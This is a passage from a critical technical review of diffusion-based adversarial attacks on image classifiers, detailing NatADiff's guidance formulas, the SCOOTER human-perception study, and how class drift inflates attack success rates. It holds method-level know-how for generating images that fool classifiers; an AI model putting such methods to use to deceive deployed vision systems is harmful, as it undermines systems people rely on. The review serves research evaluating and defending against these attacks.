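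The method uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 200 DDIM steps. It combines adversarial guidance with four further components.

**Averaging over image transforms.** At each guided step, NatADiff decodes the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$, applies several transforms $\mathcal{T}_i$ to it, and averages the surrogate's raw class scores $h$. It then takes the gradient of the wrong class's log-probability:

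$$g = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_{y_a}\!\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_i h\big(\mathcal{T}_i(\hat{x}_0)\big)\right).$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy latent, and $p_{y_a}$ turns the averaged scores into a probability for the wrong class $y_a$. A pixel pattern that works in one position usually fails after a crop or rotation, so its contribution tends to average out, while a visible feature such as a beak remains recognisable in most of the copies. Shen and colleagues had used the same idea for ordinary guidance. When they averaged ResNet-50's gradient over ten transforms, the colour and shape of the target bird began to appear. NatADiff also rescales $g$ to length 1, so the strength of the guidance does not depend on the size of the classifier's gradient.

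**Guidance towards both classes.** Stable Diffusion receives one prompt with the name of the intended class and another that joins both names, such as "banana and burger". Let $v_y$ be the difference that the intended-class prompt makes to the noise prediction, compared with an empty prompt, and $v_{\text{both}}$ the difference that the joint prompt makes. The guided prediction is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\,\rho\, v_{\text{both}} - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

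The weight $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1, shifts guidance from the intended class to the joint prompt. In the main experiments, $\omega$ and $\rho$ were both 7.5 and $\mu$ was 0.2, so the intended class had a weight of 6 and the joint prompt had a weight of 1.5. With $\mu = 0$, guidance comes only from the intended-class prompt and the classifier.

Collins and colleagues call this adversarial boundary guidance and describe its direction as the intersection of the classes. However, the word "and" doesn't guarantee that a diffusion model will produce an intersection. The model may generate a burger with some banana-like features or a burger next to a banana.

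**Time-travel sampling.** Strong guidance can leave the sample in a state from which the diffusion model cannot make a good picture. NatADiff therefore takes a denoising step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, adds noise to return to level $t$, and denoises again:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

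The sampler runs each such step five times, but only between timesteps 800 and 500 of the 1,000 used in training. The repetitions give the model more chances to repair the picture. From timestep 700 onwards, the sampler also applies the classifier's gradient several times at the same noise level.

One version of NatADiff targets a wrong class picked at random. The other targets the class whose name is closest in meaning to that of the intended class, as measured by the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. (The paper's algorithm listing prints a minimum where the formula and the text require a maximum.) The paper calls the second version "untargeted", although it aims at a particular class. Features of a similar class are easier to blend in, but the resulting errors can be subtle, such as confusing two breeds of dog.

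If ResNet-50 does not return the wrong class at the end of a run, NatADiff increases $s$ and tries again, for up to five attempts in total. One picture takes about 103 seconds on average, compared with 13.5 seconds for plain adversarial guidance.

### What happens when μ increases

An appendix to the paper tests six values of $\mu$ with random target classes and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Success is the mean rate of misclassification over nine classifiers, including the surrogate:

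| $\mu$ | Mean success | FID to ImageNet validation photographs | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 52.1% | 67.7 | 78.9 |
| 0.1 | 53.4% | 63.6 | 78.1 |
| 0.2 | 56.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| 0.3 | 60.1% | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| 0.4 | 65.1% | 63.4 | 80.2 |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 61.7 | 80.1 |

The setting $\mu = 0.5$ gives the best success rate and the best FID, which measures distance to ordinary photographs. At large values of $\mu$, however, some pictures showed objects of both the intended class and the wrong one, and others showed only the wrong class. Neither measure penalises such a change of class.

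Pictures that show both objects are also a problem, because either label could be correct. ImageNet-A excludes photographs with several objects, so these pictures would not have qualified.

Collins and colleagues chose $\mu = 0.2$ because they found neither problem when they inspected the images at that setting, and because it gave the lowest distance to ImageNet-A. The inspection is the better reason, since the distances at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 differ by less than one point. The value of $\mu$ at which a picture changed class also varied between pairs of classes, so no single setting is safe for all of them.

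The paper gives another argument that the pictures lie between the two classes. For twelve pairs of classes, it plots features from ResNet-50's penultimate layer in two dimensions. NatADiff's pictures form clusters between the real pictures of the intended class and those of the wrong class. But ResNet-50 was also the surrogate, so the attack had directly changed what this network computed. A perturbation that people cannot see could move the features in the same way.

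### Success rates on nine classifiers

In the main comparison, each method produced pictures with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and nine classifiers labelled them. NatADiff supplied 2,000 pictures per experiment. The last column is the mean over the eight classifiers other than ResNet-50, calculated from the paper's individual rates:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Mean of all nine | Mean of the other eight |
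|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| Plain guidance, random target | 99.6% | 39.0% | 31.4% |
| Plain guidance, similar target | 99.9% | 45.7% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 56.8% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 68.2% | 64.3% |

NatADiff with a similar target had by far the highest mean success rate. Its mean over all nine classifiers was 67.4% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 69.7% with ViT-H, a large vision transformer. It also fooled an adversarially trained ResNet on 65.3% of pictures and an adversarially trained Inception network on 66.8%.

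The comparison with ACA and DiffAttack is uneven because those attacks start from photographs, of which the classifiers mislabel only 5.7%, while NatADiff starts from a class name. The NatADiff paper gives no error rate for Stable Diffusion pictures made without an attack. That rate may be high, since a class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine. In a test of 50 pictures made with very weak classifier guidance, ResNet-50 mislabelled 38% and the other eight classifiers mislabelled 33% on average. The joint prompt may have caused some of these errors, but others probably came from the generator.

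Plain guidance and NatADiff both use Stable Diffusion, so comparing them is more informative. For random targets, the mean rises from 39.0% with plain guidance to 52.1% with NatADiff at $\mu = 0$, and to 56.8% at $\mu = 0.2$. Most of the gain thus comes from components other than the joint prompt, including the transforms, time travel and the earlier start. Removing only the transforms from the full method lowers the mean to 48.7%. The wording of the joint prompt matters less. Eight variants, tested on 150 pictures each, gave means between 54.7% and 62.4%.

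NatADiff's pictures also survived the defences better. Averaging over crops, rotations and greyscale copies reduced the similar-target version's success on ResNet-50 only from 99.3% to 96.6%, and the random version's from 96.9% to 85.7%. Visible features would be expected to survive these transforms, but a faint pattern could too, because NatADiff also optimised its pictures to survive image transforms. A diffusion-based purifier is a more independent test. After purification, the similar-target version succeeded on 71.3% of pictures, compared with 42.4% for plain guidance. The purifier causes errors of its own, but the gap suggests that NatADiff changes more than fine noise.

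Random targets with ViT-H as the surrogate gave the highest mean success rate, 73.2%, but Collins and colleagues found conspicuous artefacts in these pictures and concluded that they had inflated the rate. The pictures' FID to the validation photographs was 88.0, compared with 53.9 for similar targets. Collins and colleagues suggest that ViT-H has more accurate boundaries between unrelated classes, which makes it hard for the diffusion model to produce a natural picture on the wrong side. In the constructed example, this corresponds to a classifier with a small $b$ and a sampler that is still meant to preserve the intended class, so the picture stops looking natural before it becomes a valid error.

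NatADiff also worked on Oxford Pets, a collection of photographs of cat and dog breeds. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and similar targets, its pictures fooled a ResNet-152 37.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% for plain guidance. When two breeds look alike, a small visible change may change the true class, and few people could tell that it had.

### ImageNet-A as a yardstick

Collins and colleagues claim that NatADiff's pictures resemble real test errors more closely than those from plain adversarial guidance. Their evidence is the FID to the misclassified photographs in ImageNet-A:

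| Pictures | ResNet-50 surrogate | Inception-v3 surrogate | ViT-H surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 76.8 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| ACA | 77.9 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| Plain guidance, random target | 92.4 | 89.2 | 95.2 |
| NatADiff, random target | 77.3 | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Plain guidance, similar target | 92.7 | 93.3 | 98.8 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 95.9 | 98.9 | 96.2 |

Unaltered photographs have a distance of 94.7 from ImageNet-A. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the claim holds for random targets, where NatADiff lowers the distance from 92.4 to 77.3, but not for similar targets, where the distance rises from 92.7 to 95.9. The results for Inception-v3 follow the same pattern, and the differences with ViT-H are small. The version that transfers best from ResNet-50 is therefore not the one closest to ImageNet-A.

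The paper attributes the difference to natural errors often mixing unrelated classes, as random targets do. Its ablation suggests that this mixing is less important than the explanation implies. With $\mu = 0$ and no joint prompt, the distance is 78.9, so the joint prompt accounts for only 1.6 of the 15.1 points by which random-target NatADiff improves on plain guidance.

DiffAttack does slightly better than NatADiff with a ResNet-50 surrogate, although it doesn't prompt for a second class and stays close to a source photograph. Collins and colleagues say DiffAttack and ACA have low distances because their source photographs were already close to ImageNet-A. The reported distance of 94.7 for the unaltered photographs contradicts this explanation, since the attacks themselves must have lowered it by 17 or 18 points.

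One possible explanation is that ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a network had trouble classifying, so any attack that weakens the usual features of a class, whether with artefacts, altered textures or misleading objects, might move a set of pictures closer to ImageNet-A. In line with this, the distance from ordinary validation photographs is 66.5 for random-target NatADiff and 48.9 for plain guidance, and random-target NatADiff also has a lower Inception score.

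FID ignores labels, so a low distance to ImageNet-A also does not show that classifiers misclassify the generated images for the same reasons as real photographs. A more direct test would compare the mistakes, for example by checking whether classifiers that mistake generated snails for cockroaches do the same with photographs of snails, and whether the same shadows cause it.

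## How natural the images look to people

Papers on diffusion-based attacks often call their images natural or imperceptible. These words can mean that an image looks like a real photograph, that it doesn't look altered, or that it still shows its intended class. A photograph of a wolf under a purple filter looks altered but still shows a wolf, and a realistic image can show the wrong animal. Realism ratings therefore can't replace a label check, in which people name the object.

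The wording of the question also affects what people judge. The experiments in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) used pictures with one subtle fault, such as a shadow or reflection that did not fit the scene. The experimenters worried that a general question about naturalness would lead some participants to judge a picture's aesthetics instead of its physical plausibility, so they asked about one feature at a time, such as the shape of the shadow on the floor.

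### The SCOOTER study

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, had 346 people rate pictures from six attacks. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example starts from a photograph $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the victim classifier $f$ gets right. The attack turns $x$ into $x'$ without a bound on pixel distance. The result must meet three conditions:

1. People most often give $x'$ the same label as $x$.
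2. The victim gives $x'$ a different label from the one people most often give it.
3. People's average rating of how modified the picture looks is close to their average for real photographs: $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]| \le \Delta$, where $R_H$ is the rating and $\Delta$ a chosen tolerance.

Under the requirements on $x$, an attack does not count as a success if the victim already misclassified the original photograph, or if the photograph shows two objects and so has two defensible labels. The definition also excludes images generated from scratch, such as those from AdvDiff and NatADiff, because they have no original.

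The third condition compares attacked pictures with photographs from the same collection, not with ideal photorealism. Many ImageNet photographs have low resolution or odd lighting, so attacked pictures with the same defects can still meet the condition. Because the condition concerns averages, the study applies it to an attack's whole output. Participants never named the object in a picture, so the experiments did not test the first condition.

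Three of the attacks use diffusion models. DiffAttack and ACA search for a latent, and AdvPP steers a model tuned to a single photograph. The other three change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole photograph, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation model, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each segment with colours that are common for that kind of object.

All six attacks started from the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs and targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which resists pixel changes of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that showed a single ImageNet object and that the model classified correctly with high confidence. They removed pictures with watermarks, filters or other visible edits unless cropping could fix them.

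Each attack had its own group of participants, 50 for each diffusion attack and 61 to 74 for each colour attack. Volunteers first took a colour-vision test, because many attacks change colours. They then read an explanation of common edits and had to pick the edited picture in at least five of six pairs.

In the main task, each participant saw 106 pictures, one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 successful attacks and six attention checks. They rated each picture from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Three of the attention checks were heavily corrupted photographs, and the other three contained written instructions to choose a particular rating. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. Participants saw random selections, so they did not usually see both a photograph and its attacked version.

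This design grew out of a shorter prototype, *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which planned a 13-minute study.

### Testing for equivalence

Most experiments look for a difference between two groups, but failing to find one is not evidence that there is none, because the experiment may have been too small or too noisy to detect it. To support a claim that people cannot tell attacked pictures from real ones, a researcher has to show that any difference is smaller than some margin.

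Fazlija and colleagues did this with two one-sided tests and a margin of 0.2 rating points. Let $\hat d$ be the mean rating of real photographs minus the mean rating of attacked pictures, and let $\mathrm{SE}$ be its standard error, the typical size of its random fluctuation. The tests use

$$t_L = \frac{\hat d + 0.2}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{0.2 - \hat d}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

A large $t_L$ is evidence that the true gap is above −0.2, and a large $t_U$ is evidence that it is below 0.2. An attack passes only if both values are above about 1.65, the threshold for a big sample at the usual 5% level. The standard error comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences in how strict the raters are and how hard the pictures are to judge.

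Three hypothetical results show how this differs from an ordinary test:

| Gap $\hat d$ | SE | Ordinary test for a difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | finds none | fails ($t_U = 0.25$) |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | finds one | passes ($t_U = 2.5$) |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | finds one | fails ($t_U = -8$) |

The data in the first row are too noisy to support either conclusion. In the second row, the groups differ by less than the margin. Only the third row gives good evidence of a difference larger than the margin.

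Fazlija and colleagues set the margin using data from the three colour experiments. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants per attack and calculated each group's mean rating of the real photographs. The most extreme group's mean differed from the full sample's by 0.19. A margin of 0.2 therefore reflects how much mean ratings vary between groups of participants, not how large a difference would make somebody suspicious. The choice of margin did not affect the verdicts, because every gap was larger than 1.

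### How people rated the attacks

No attack passed. The table includes a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which Fazlija and colleagues tested later with another 50 participants. It generates images to fool a group of other classifiers, without access to the target classifier, and searches for the smallest change that works.

| Attack | Success on the victim | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
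|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

Fazlija and colleagues take the failed equivalence tests as significant evidence that people can see the changes. A failed test alone doesn't establish this, as the first row of the hypothetical table shows, but p-values this close to 1 do. For GA-DMI-FSA, the test for a gap below 0.2 had a p-value of 0.99985, so the opposite test, for a gap above 0.2, has a p-value of 0.00015. The reported p-value for each of the other six attacks was 1.000, so the evidence for them is at least as clear.

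Among the diffusion attacks, DiffAttack mostly changed edges in the background and often produced unnaturally smooth textures or damaged written text. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed parts of the background. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as "entirely new images that only vaguely resemble their original input image", often with an abstract main object and a less detailed background.

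ACA's pictures nevertheless received better ratings than DiffAttack's. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports a later user study, with pictures made against an ordinary ResNet-50, in which the order was reversed for similarity to the original photograph, with DiffAttack scoring 0.76 and ACA 0.28. The two results are compatible because a picture with an obvious sign of editing, such as a smeared patch, can still be much closer to its original than a picture with none. SCOOTER's participants judged each picture without its original beside it, so they could notice only the signs of editing.

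SemanticAdv's simple colour shift received a slightly better naturalness rating than ACA and a clearly better one than DiffAttack, so using a diffusion model did not guarantee a more natural result. However, the gap between the ratings of real photographs and adversarial images was slightly smaller for ACA than for SemanticAdv, because ACA's participants also rated the real photographs lower.

Real photographs received average ratings between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the first six experiments, but only 0.72 alongside ACA's pictures and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. Participants in those two experiments also spent over eight seconds on each picture, compared with about six in the others. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the more convincing attacks made people doubt the real photographs too. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean the same thing in every experiment.

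Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between the success rate and the rating of the attacked pictures is −0.89, so the more successful attacks tended to look more altered. Fazlija and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with its imperceptibility. Seven attacks is a small sample, but a trade-off between success and naturalness is plausible. Participants rated only pictures that fooled the classifier, so the rated pictures from an attack that succeeds on 8% of photographs may be mainly those that needed only a small change. AdvPP's comparatively good rating therefore does not show that it could have fooled the classifier as often as ACA did and still looked as natural.

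### Automatic scores and human ratings

Attack papers often use automatic scores instead of asking people. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the papers on DiffAttack, ACA and AdvDiffuser used only such scores. Chen and colleagues used FID to indicate whether people would notice DiffAttack's changes. They also reported an LPIPS distance of 0.137 from the originals with a ResNet-50 surrogate, compared with 0.383 for NCF. Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey compares attacks on five criteria, including success rate and evasion of defences, but none is a human judgement of naturalness.

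SCOOTER compared eight automatic scores with the human ratings. Four measured how far the attacked images were from the real photographs, either as a set or individually, and four measured fidelity and variety. For each score, the best of the six attacks received five points and the worst received none. NCF had the highest total, 31 of 40 points, although people had rated it worst. DiffAttack received 21, AdvPP 17 and ACA 11.

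NCF leads partly because two of the eight scores in the total measure how much of the variety in the real photographs the attacked pictures cover. NCF ranked first on both, but variety has little to do with whether a picture looks edited.

Unequal sample sizes may also explain some of the disagreement between the human ratings and one of the scores, a Fréchet distance that uses the same formula as FID but with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. A Fréchet distance tends to be too high when it is computed from few images, because they give a poor estimate of the covariance of so many features. NCF, whose success rate gave it about 2,700 pictures, had the best value, 147. AdvPP had only 241 pictures and the worst value, 1,865.

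A second analysis avoids this problem by looking at individual pictures. Fazlija and colleagues took 15 scores that compare an attacked picture with its original and calculated how well each agreed with people's ratings. The best overall was TOPIQ, a neural network trained to predict image quality. Its rank correlations with the ratings were:

| Attack | Rank correlation between TOPIQ and people |
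|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 0.46 |
| DiffAttack | 0.27 |
| ACA | 0.14 |
| NCF | 0.13 |
| AdvPP | 0.10 |
| cAdv | −0.06 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that TOPIQ and people put the pictures in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. Only SemanticAdv exceeded 0.3. Some of the other correlations may be low because the human averages are noisy. 50 people each rated 50 attacked pictures, which gives only about two ratings per picture for DiffAttack and ACA. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason for AdvPP's low correlation, because its 241 pictures received about ten ratings each.

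The automatic scores also differ from the participants' judgements because they measure distance from an original that the participants did not see. A picture with a new but believable background would get a poor score but could still look real.

Other scores rate a picture without comparing it to an original, and an attacked picture can score well for reasons other than looking real. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports that its attacked pictures had higher aesthetic scores than the unaltered photographs, so these scores cannot measure how far the attacked pictures fall short of looking real. The paper acknowledges that numerical scores do not fully measure visual consistency. It also compares the pictures by eye and reports that ACA disrupted the structure of the originals.

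Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a cheap first screen. It rated 89% of DiffAttack's images negatively, but only 29% of AdvPP's.

### Did the robust victim make the changes more visible?

A classifier that resists small pixel changes forces the attacker to make larger ones. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool robust networks reliably. The attacks in SCOOTER targeted a robust classifier and used photographs that were among those it classified most confidently, so they probably needed even larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues note that the colour attacks look less conspicuous in the papers that introduced them. They suggest that either the earlier victims were weaker or those papers showed favourable examples.

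To check whether their findings depend on which classifier is attacked, Fazlija and colleagues tested the attacked pictures on four ordinary classifiers. They found almost no relation between how many of these a picture fooled and how natural people thought it looked. The strongest correlation was −0.16, for DiffAttack. They conclude that their findings are not specific to the classifier they attacked. But the attacks generated all of these pictures against the robust ResNet-50, so the test can't show how visible the changes would have been with a target that was easier to fool.

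The AdvPP paper has more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, then showed people each original next to its attacked version for ten seconds and asked which one a computer had modified. Random guesses would be wrong half the time. Participants were wrong on 31.2% of pairs at the weakest attack setting and 25.4% at the strongest, so they found the altered picture about 70% to 75% of the time. AdvPP's changes were thus often visible even though the attacked classifier was not a robust one, although comparing pictures side by side is easier than SCOOTER's task.

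Viewing conditions can also make a large difference. In the crowd study from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced cAdv, people saw each pair of pictures for three seconds and chose the cAdv picture as the realistic one 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In Zhang and colleagues' ten-second test, people mistook the original for the modified picture in only 16.9% of cAdv pairs. The studies used different images and may have used different attack settings, so viewing time may not explain the whole difference. Still, a claim that people cannot see an attack's changes means little without a description of the viewing conditions.

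### Participants who were looking for edits

SCOOTER recruited participants with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?" They then studied examples of edits, passed a test of spotting them, and could move up a leaderboard by rating more pictures correctly. People who see a picture in ordinary use have no such preparation and may miss changes that these participants found. The ratings are therefore more relevant to an inspector who suspects an attack than to a casual viewer.

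The entry test probably had little effect by itself. For cAdv, when Fazlija and colleagues included seven people who had identified only four of the six edited pictures, the mean rating of the attacked pictures changed from −1.67 to −1.65. Participants were younger than the general population, with a median age of 29, and many lived in South Africa. The gap remained in every age group.

A more serious problem is that the study did not include photographs that had passed through the diffusion model without an attack. DiffAttack encodes a photograph, partly inverts it and decodes the result, and these steps can damage small lettering or fine texture even if nobody changes the latent. The ratings therefore combine the effect of any such damage with the effect of the classifier's gradient.

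Image size may have given participants another clue. DiffAttack produced pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP pictures of 256 by 256, while most of the real photographs kept their original dimensions. Unless the display removed this difference, participants could have recognised some attacked pictures by their shape or blur. These traces matter to an attacker who needs to pass off the file as a photograph, but less to a researcher who wants to know whether adversarial guidance itself makes a picture look unnatural.

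### Images drawn from noise

SCOOTER's ratings of DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA do not apply to AdvDiff and NatADiff, which start from noise. People can still judge whether AdvDiff and NatADiff images look real, but the comparison should include images made by the same generator without adversarial guidance. Otherwise, participants may be reacting to the generator's usual flaws.

An earlier study of GAN images, *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), used this kind of control. People judged whether pictures from the generator StyleGAN were real or fake. They took 74.7% of the unattacked pictures for real, compared with 74.3% when the attack changed the inputs that control fine detail and 70.8% when it changed the inputs that control broader features. The attacks therefore lowered the share taken for real by at most about four percentage points, while people judged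 roughly a quarter of the unattacked pictures fake because of the generator's own flaws.

For AdvDiff and NatADiff, the same test would compare guided and unguided pictures made from the same starting noise. People might give similar ratings to AdvDiff's guided and unguided pictures, which looked almost identical in Collins and colleagues' examples. NatADiff's visible changes could make its pictures look less real than the unguided ones, or different but just as real.

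## How often the true class has changed

SCOOTER's participants never named the object in a picture, so their ratings cannot show how often an attack changed the true class. For most diffusion attacks on ImageNet, nobody seems to have published a count of such changes. The best figures come from software testing, where researchers generate images to look for faults in classifiers. In the largest of these studies, people assigned only about 41% of the misclassified images generated by a diffusion model to the intended class.

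### Invalid, changed and ambiguous images

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Even a realistic photograph of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier.

Under this definition, an image can lose its intended class in several ways:

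- An invalid image shows nothing on the list. It may be a smear, or a sharp picture of something the task does not cover.
- A valid image of another class clearly shows an object on the list, but not the one the researcher asked for.
- An ambiguous image divides the people who label it, or fits two classes at once.

The attack success rate can count all of these as successes, because it only compares the classifier's label with the intended class. If an image is ambiguous, the classifier may only have switched from one defensible label to another.

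### Correcting the success rate

To find the real failure rate, one multiplies the success rate by the share of successes that people still assign to the intended class. With $f$ for the classifier, $O$ for the human labeller and $y$ for the intended class,

$$P(f \ne y,\; O = y) = P(f \ne y)\; P(O = y \mid f \ne y).$$

Estimating the second factor requires labels on the successful images. A drift rate over all generated images is not enough, because drifted images are more likely than others to succeed.

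The corrected rate leaves out errors on images that show a class other than the one requested, such as a husky that the classifier calls a fox. Lin and colleagues counted only images that still showed the requested class, so they describe their 43.5% rate for SD-NAE as a lower bound.

### Drift without an attack

Even a small amount of drift can account for many of the apparent errors. Suppose that a generator, without adversarial guidance, shows the wrong class in 2% of its images, and that a classifier is 95% accurate on both these images and the rest. Out of 1,000 images, 980 show the intended class, and the classifier mislabels 49 of them. The other 20 show a different class, and the classifier labels 19 of them correctly, but the experiment counts those 19 as errors because the labels differ from the requested class. Drifted images make up 19 of the 68 apparent errors, or about 28%.

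The calculation counts every drifted image as an apparent error if the classifier labels it correctly. This is right for a clear picture of another class, but not for an ambiguous picture that the intended label also fits. The calculation also leaves out the one drifted image that the classifier gets wrong, which would usually be another apparent error.

For a drift rate $d$ and an accuracy $a$, the drifted share of apparent errors is

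$$\frac{da}{da + (1-d)(1-a)}.$$

With $d = 2\%$, this gives:

| Classifier's accuracy | Apparent errors per 1,000 images | Share that are drifted images |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 212 | 8% |
| 90% | 116 | 16% |
| 95% | 68 | 28% |
| 99% | 30 | 67% |

As a classifier becomes more accurate, a larger share of its apparent errors come from images whose true class changed during generation. A very accurate classifier makes so few real errors that, if 2% of the images have changed class, those images account for most of its apparent errors.

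Real generators can produce images that don't match their prompts far more often than this. In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with ImageNet class names, without adversarial guidance, and ResNet-50 gave only 40% of the images the intended label. Some of the names are ambiguous. For "drake" and "black widow", the paper's examples, the generator might draw a musician or a comic-book character instead of a duck or a spider.

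Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues discarded a class name if ResNet-50 mislabelled the image generated from it. This filter cannot separate drift from classifier error, because it also removes a name when the image was right and ResNet-50 was wrong. ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 72% of unguided images for the 466 remaining names. The other 28% still include both drift and classifier error, and they are the baseline for an attack on these classes.

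### Human checks on guided and text-based attacks

In 2018, Song and colleagues had people label the images from their GAN attack. *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*, by Dai, Liang and Xiao, reports a small study on handwritten digits. Twenty participants looked for images with flipped labels among 50 digits from AdvDiff and 50 from a GAN attack, with five per class from each method. They marked a flipped label in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff (10.2%) and 425 of 1,000 for the GAN attack (42.5%).

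AdvDiff clearly did better than the GAN attack, but its 10.2% flip rate is imprecise because it comes from 50 pictures. A single picture that every participant marks as flipped adds two percentage points. If five of the 50 had truly flipped, the rate for AdvDiff's digits in general could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. To mark a flip, participants also have to know which digit the generator was meant to draw, and this knowledge can influence how they read an unclear digit.

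In another test on digits, an ordinary ResNet-18 labelled 7.9% of AdvDiff's images correctly, so the attack's measured success rate was 92.1%. If 10.2% of the successful images had changed class, the true success rate would be about 83%.

The figure may not hold for ImageNet. Dai and colleagues list a range of $(0, 0.5]$ for the guided steps on digits, compared with $(0, 0.2]$ on ImageNet, so the guidance could change the picture during more of the process. They also set the guidance to reach a high success rate per batch, and note that weaker guidance gives better images. But many ImageNet classes resemble each other more closely than most digits do.

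For SD-NAE, Lin and colleagues checked the labels themselves, under conditions that made a change of class unlikely. They generated 100 pictures for each of 100 random ImageNet classes, kept the 25 classes on which ResNet-50's accuracy was at least 90%, and chose ten of those with clear meanings, including broccoli, lion and microphone. In 87 of the 200 runs (43.5%), the picture fooled the classifier and kept its class. The other 113 runs include both pictures that never fooled the classifier and any that fooled it by changing class, so the number that changed class can't be worked out from this figure.

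*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* reports, with example pictures, that SD-NAE's images move away from their class as the number of iterations grows. The paper's own method, SD-MIAE, also adds a bounded pixel change to the finished image. This pixel change is unlikely to alter what people see, but it cannot restore the true class if changing the word embedding has removed it.

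Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks on Stable Diffusion, using the 466 class names and five images for each. They reimplemented AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser for this purpose. Their own attack, VENOM, switches the classifier's gradient off once the image gets the wrong label, and on again if later denoising undoes the error. All four attacks targeted ResNet-50, and the other columns show transfer:

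| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE | 55.2% | 57.3% | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| AdvDiffuser | 31.4% | 41.1% | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| AdvDiff | 98.8% | 60.7% | 42.5% | 58.2% |
| VENOM | 99.2% | 50.4% | 35.0% | 50.8% |

They report that nearly half of the images SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser produced were invalid, but don't describe how they counted. The success rates are consistent with this. An attack that exploits a peculiarity of ResNet-50 should work best on ResNet-50, as AdvDiff and VENOM do. SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser did about as well or better on classifiers whose gradients they had never used, which would be expected if many of their images no longer showed their true class. AdvDiffuser's success rate of 31.4% is also only slightly above the 28% of images that ResNet-50 mislabelled without any attack. The other classifiers may have had higher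 error rates without any attack, which would partly explain why SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser did so well on them.

If half of SD-NAE's images were invalid, its real success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. It would be 5% if all the invalid images were among the 55% that succeeded, and 50% if as few of them as possible were. Correcting the rate therefore requires labels for the successful images in particular.

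Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues conclude that only the success rate on the attacked classifier is reliable without manual filtering. However, that rate also counts images whose true class has changed, so VENOM's 99.2% is not corrected for them either.

In *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, Yu, Zou and colleagues show images that AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser generated for the class "cat". Some no longer showed a cat, and one of AdvDiffuser's looked more like a tiger. They also looked for indirect evidence that the true class had changed. They added each attack's images, labelled with the intended class, to a classifier's training data and retrained it. If many labels were wrong, accuracy should fall.

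On NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different surroundings, retraining with the attacks' images did lower accuracy. A DenseNet-121's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.9% with AdvDiff's images and to 81.4% with AdvDiffuser's, but rose to 82.9% with ordinary images from another diffusion model. On PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 93.7% to 94.5% with either attack's images. Poor image quality could also lower accuracy, so the retraining results suggest drift on NICO++ but cannot measure it.

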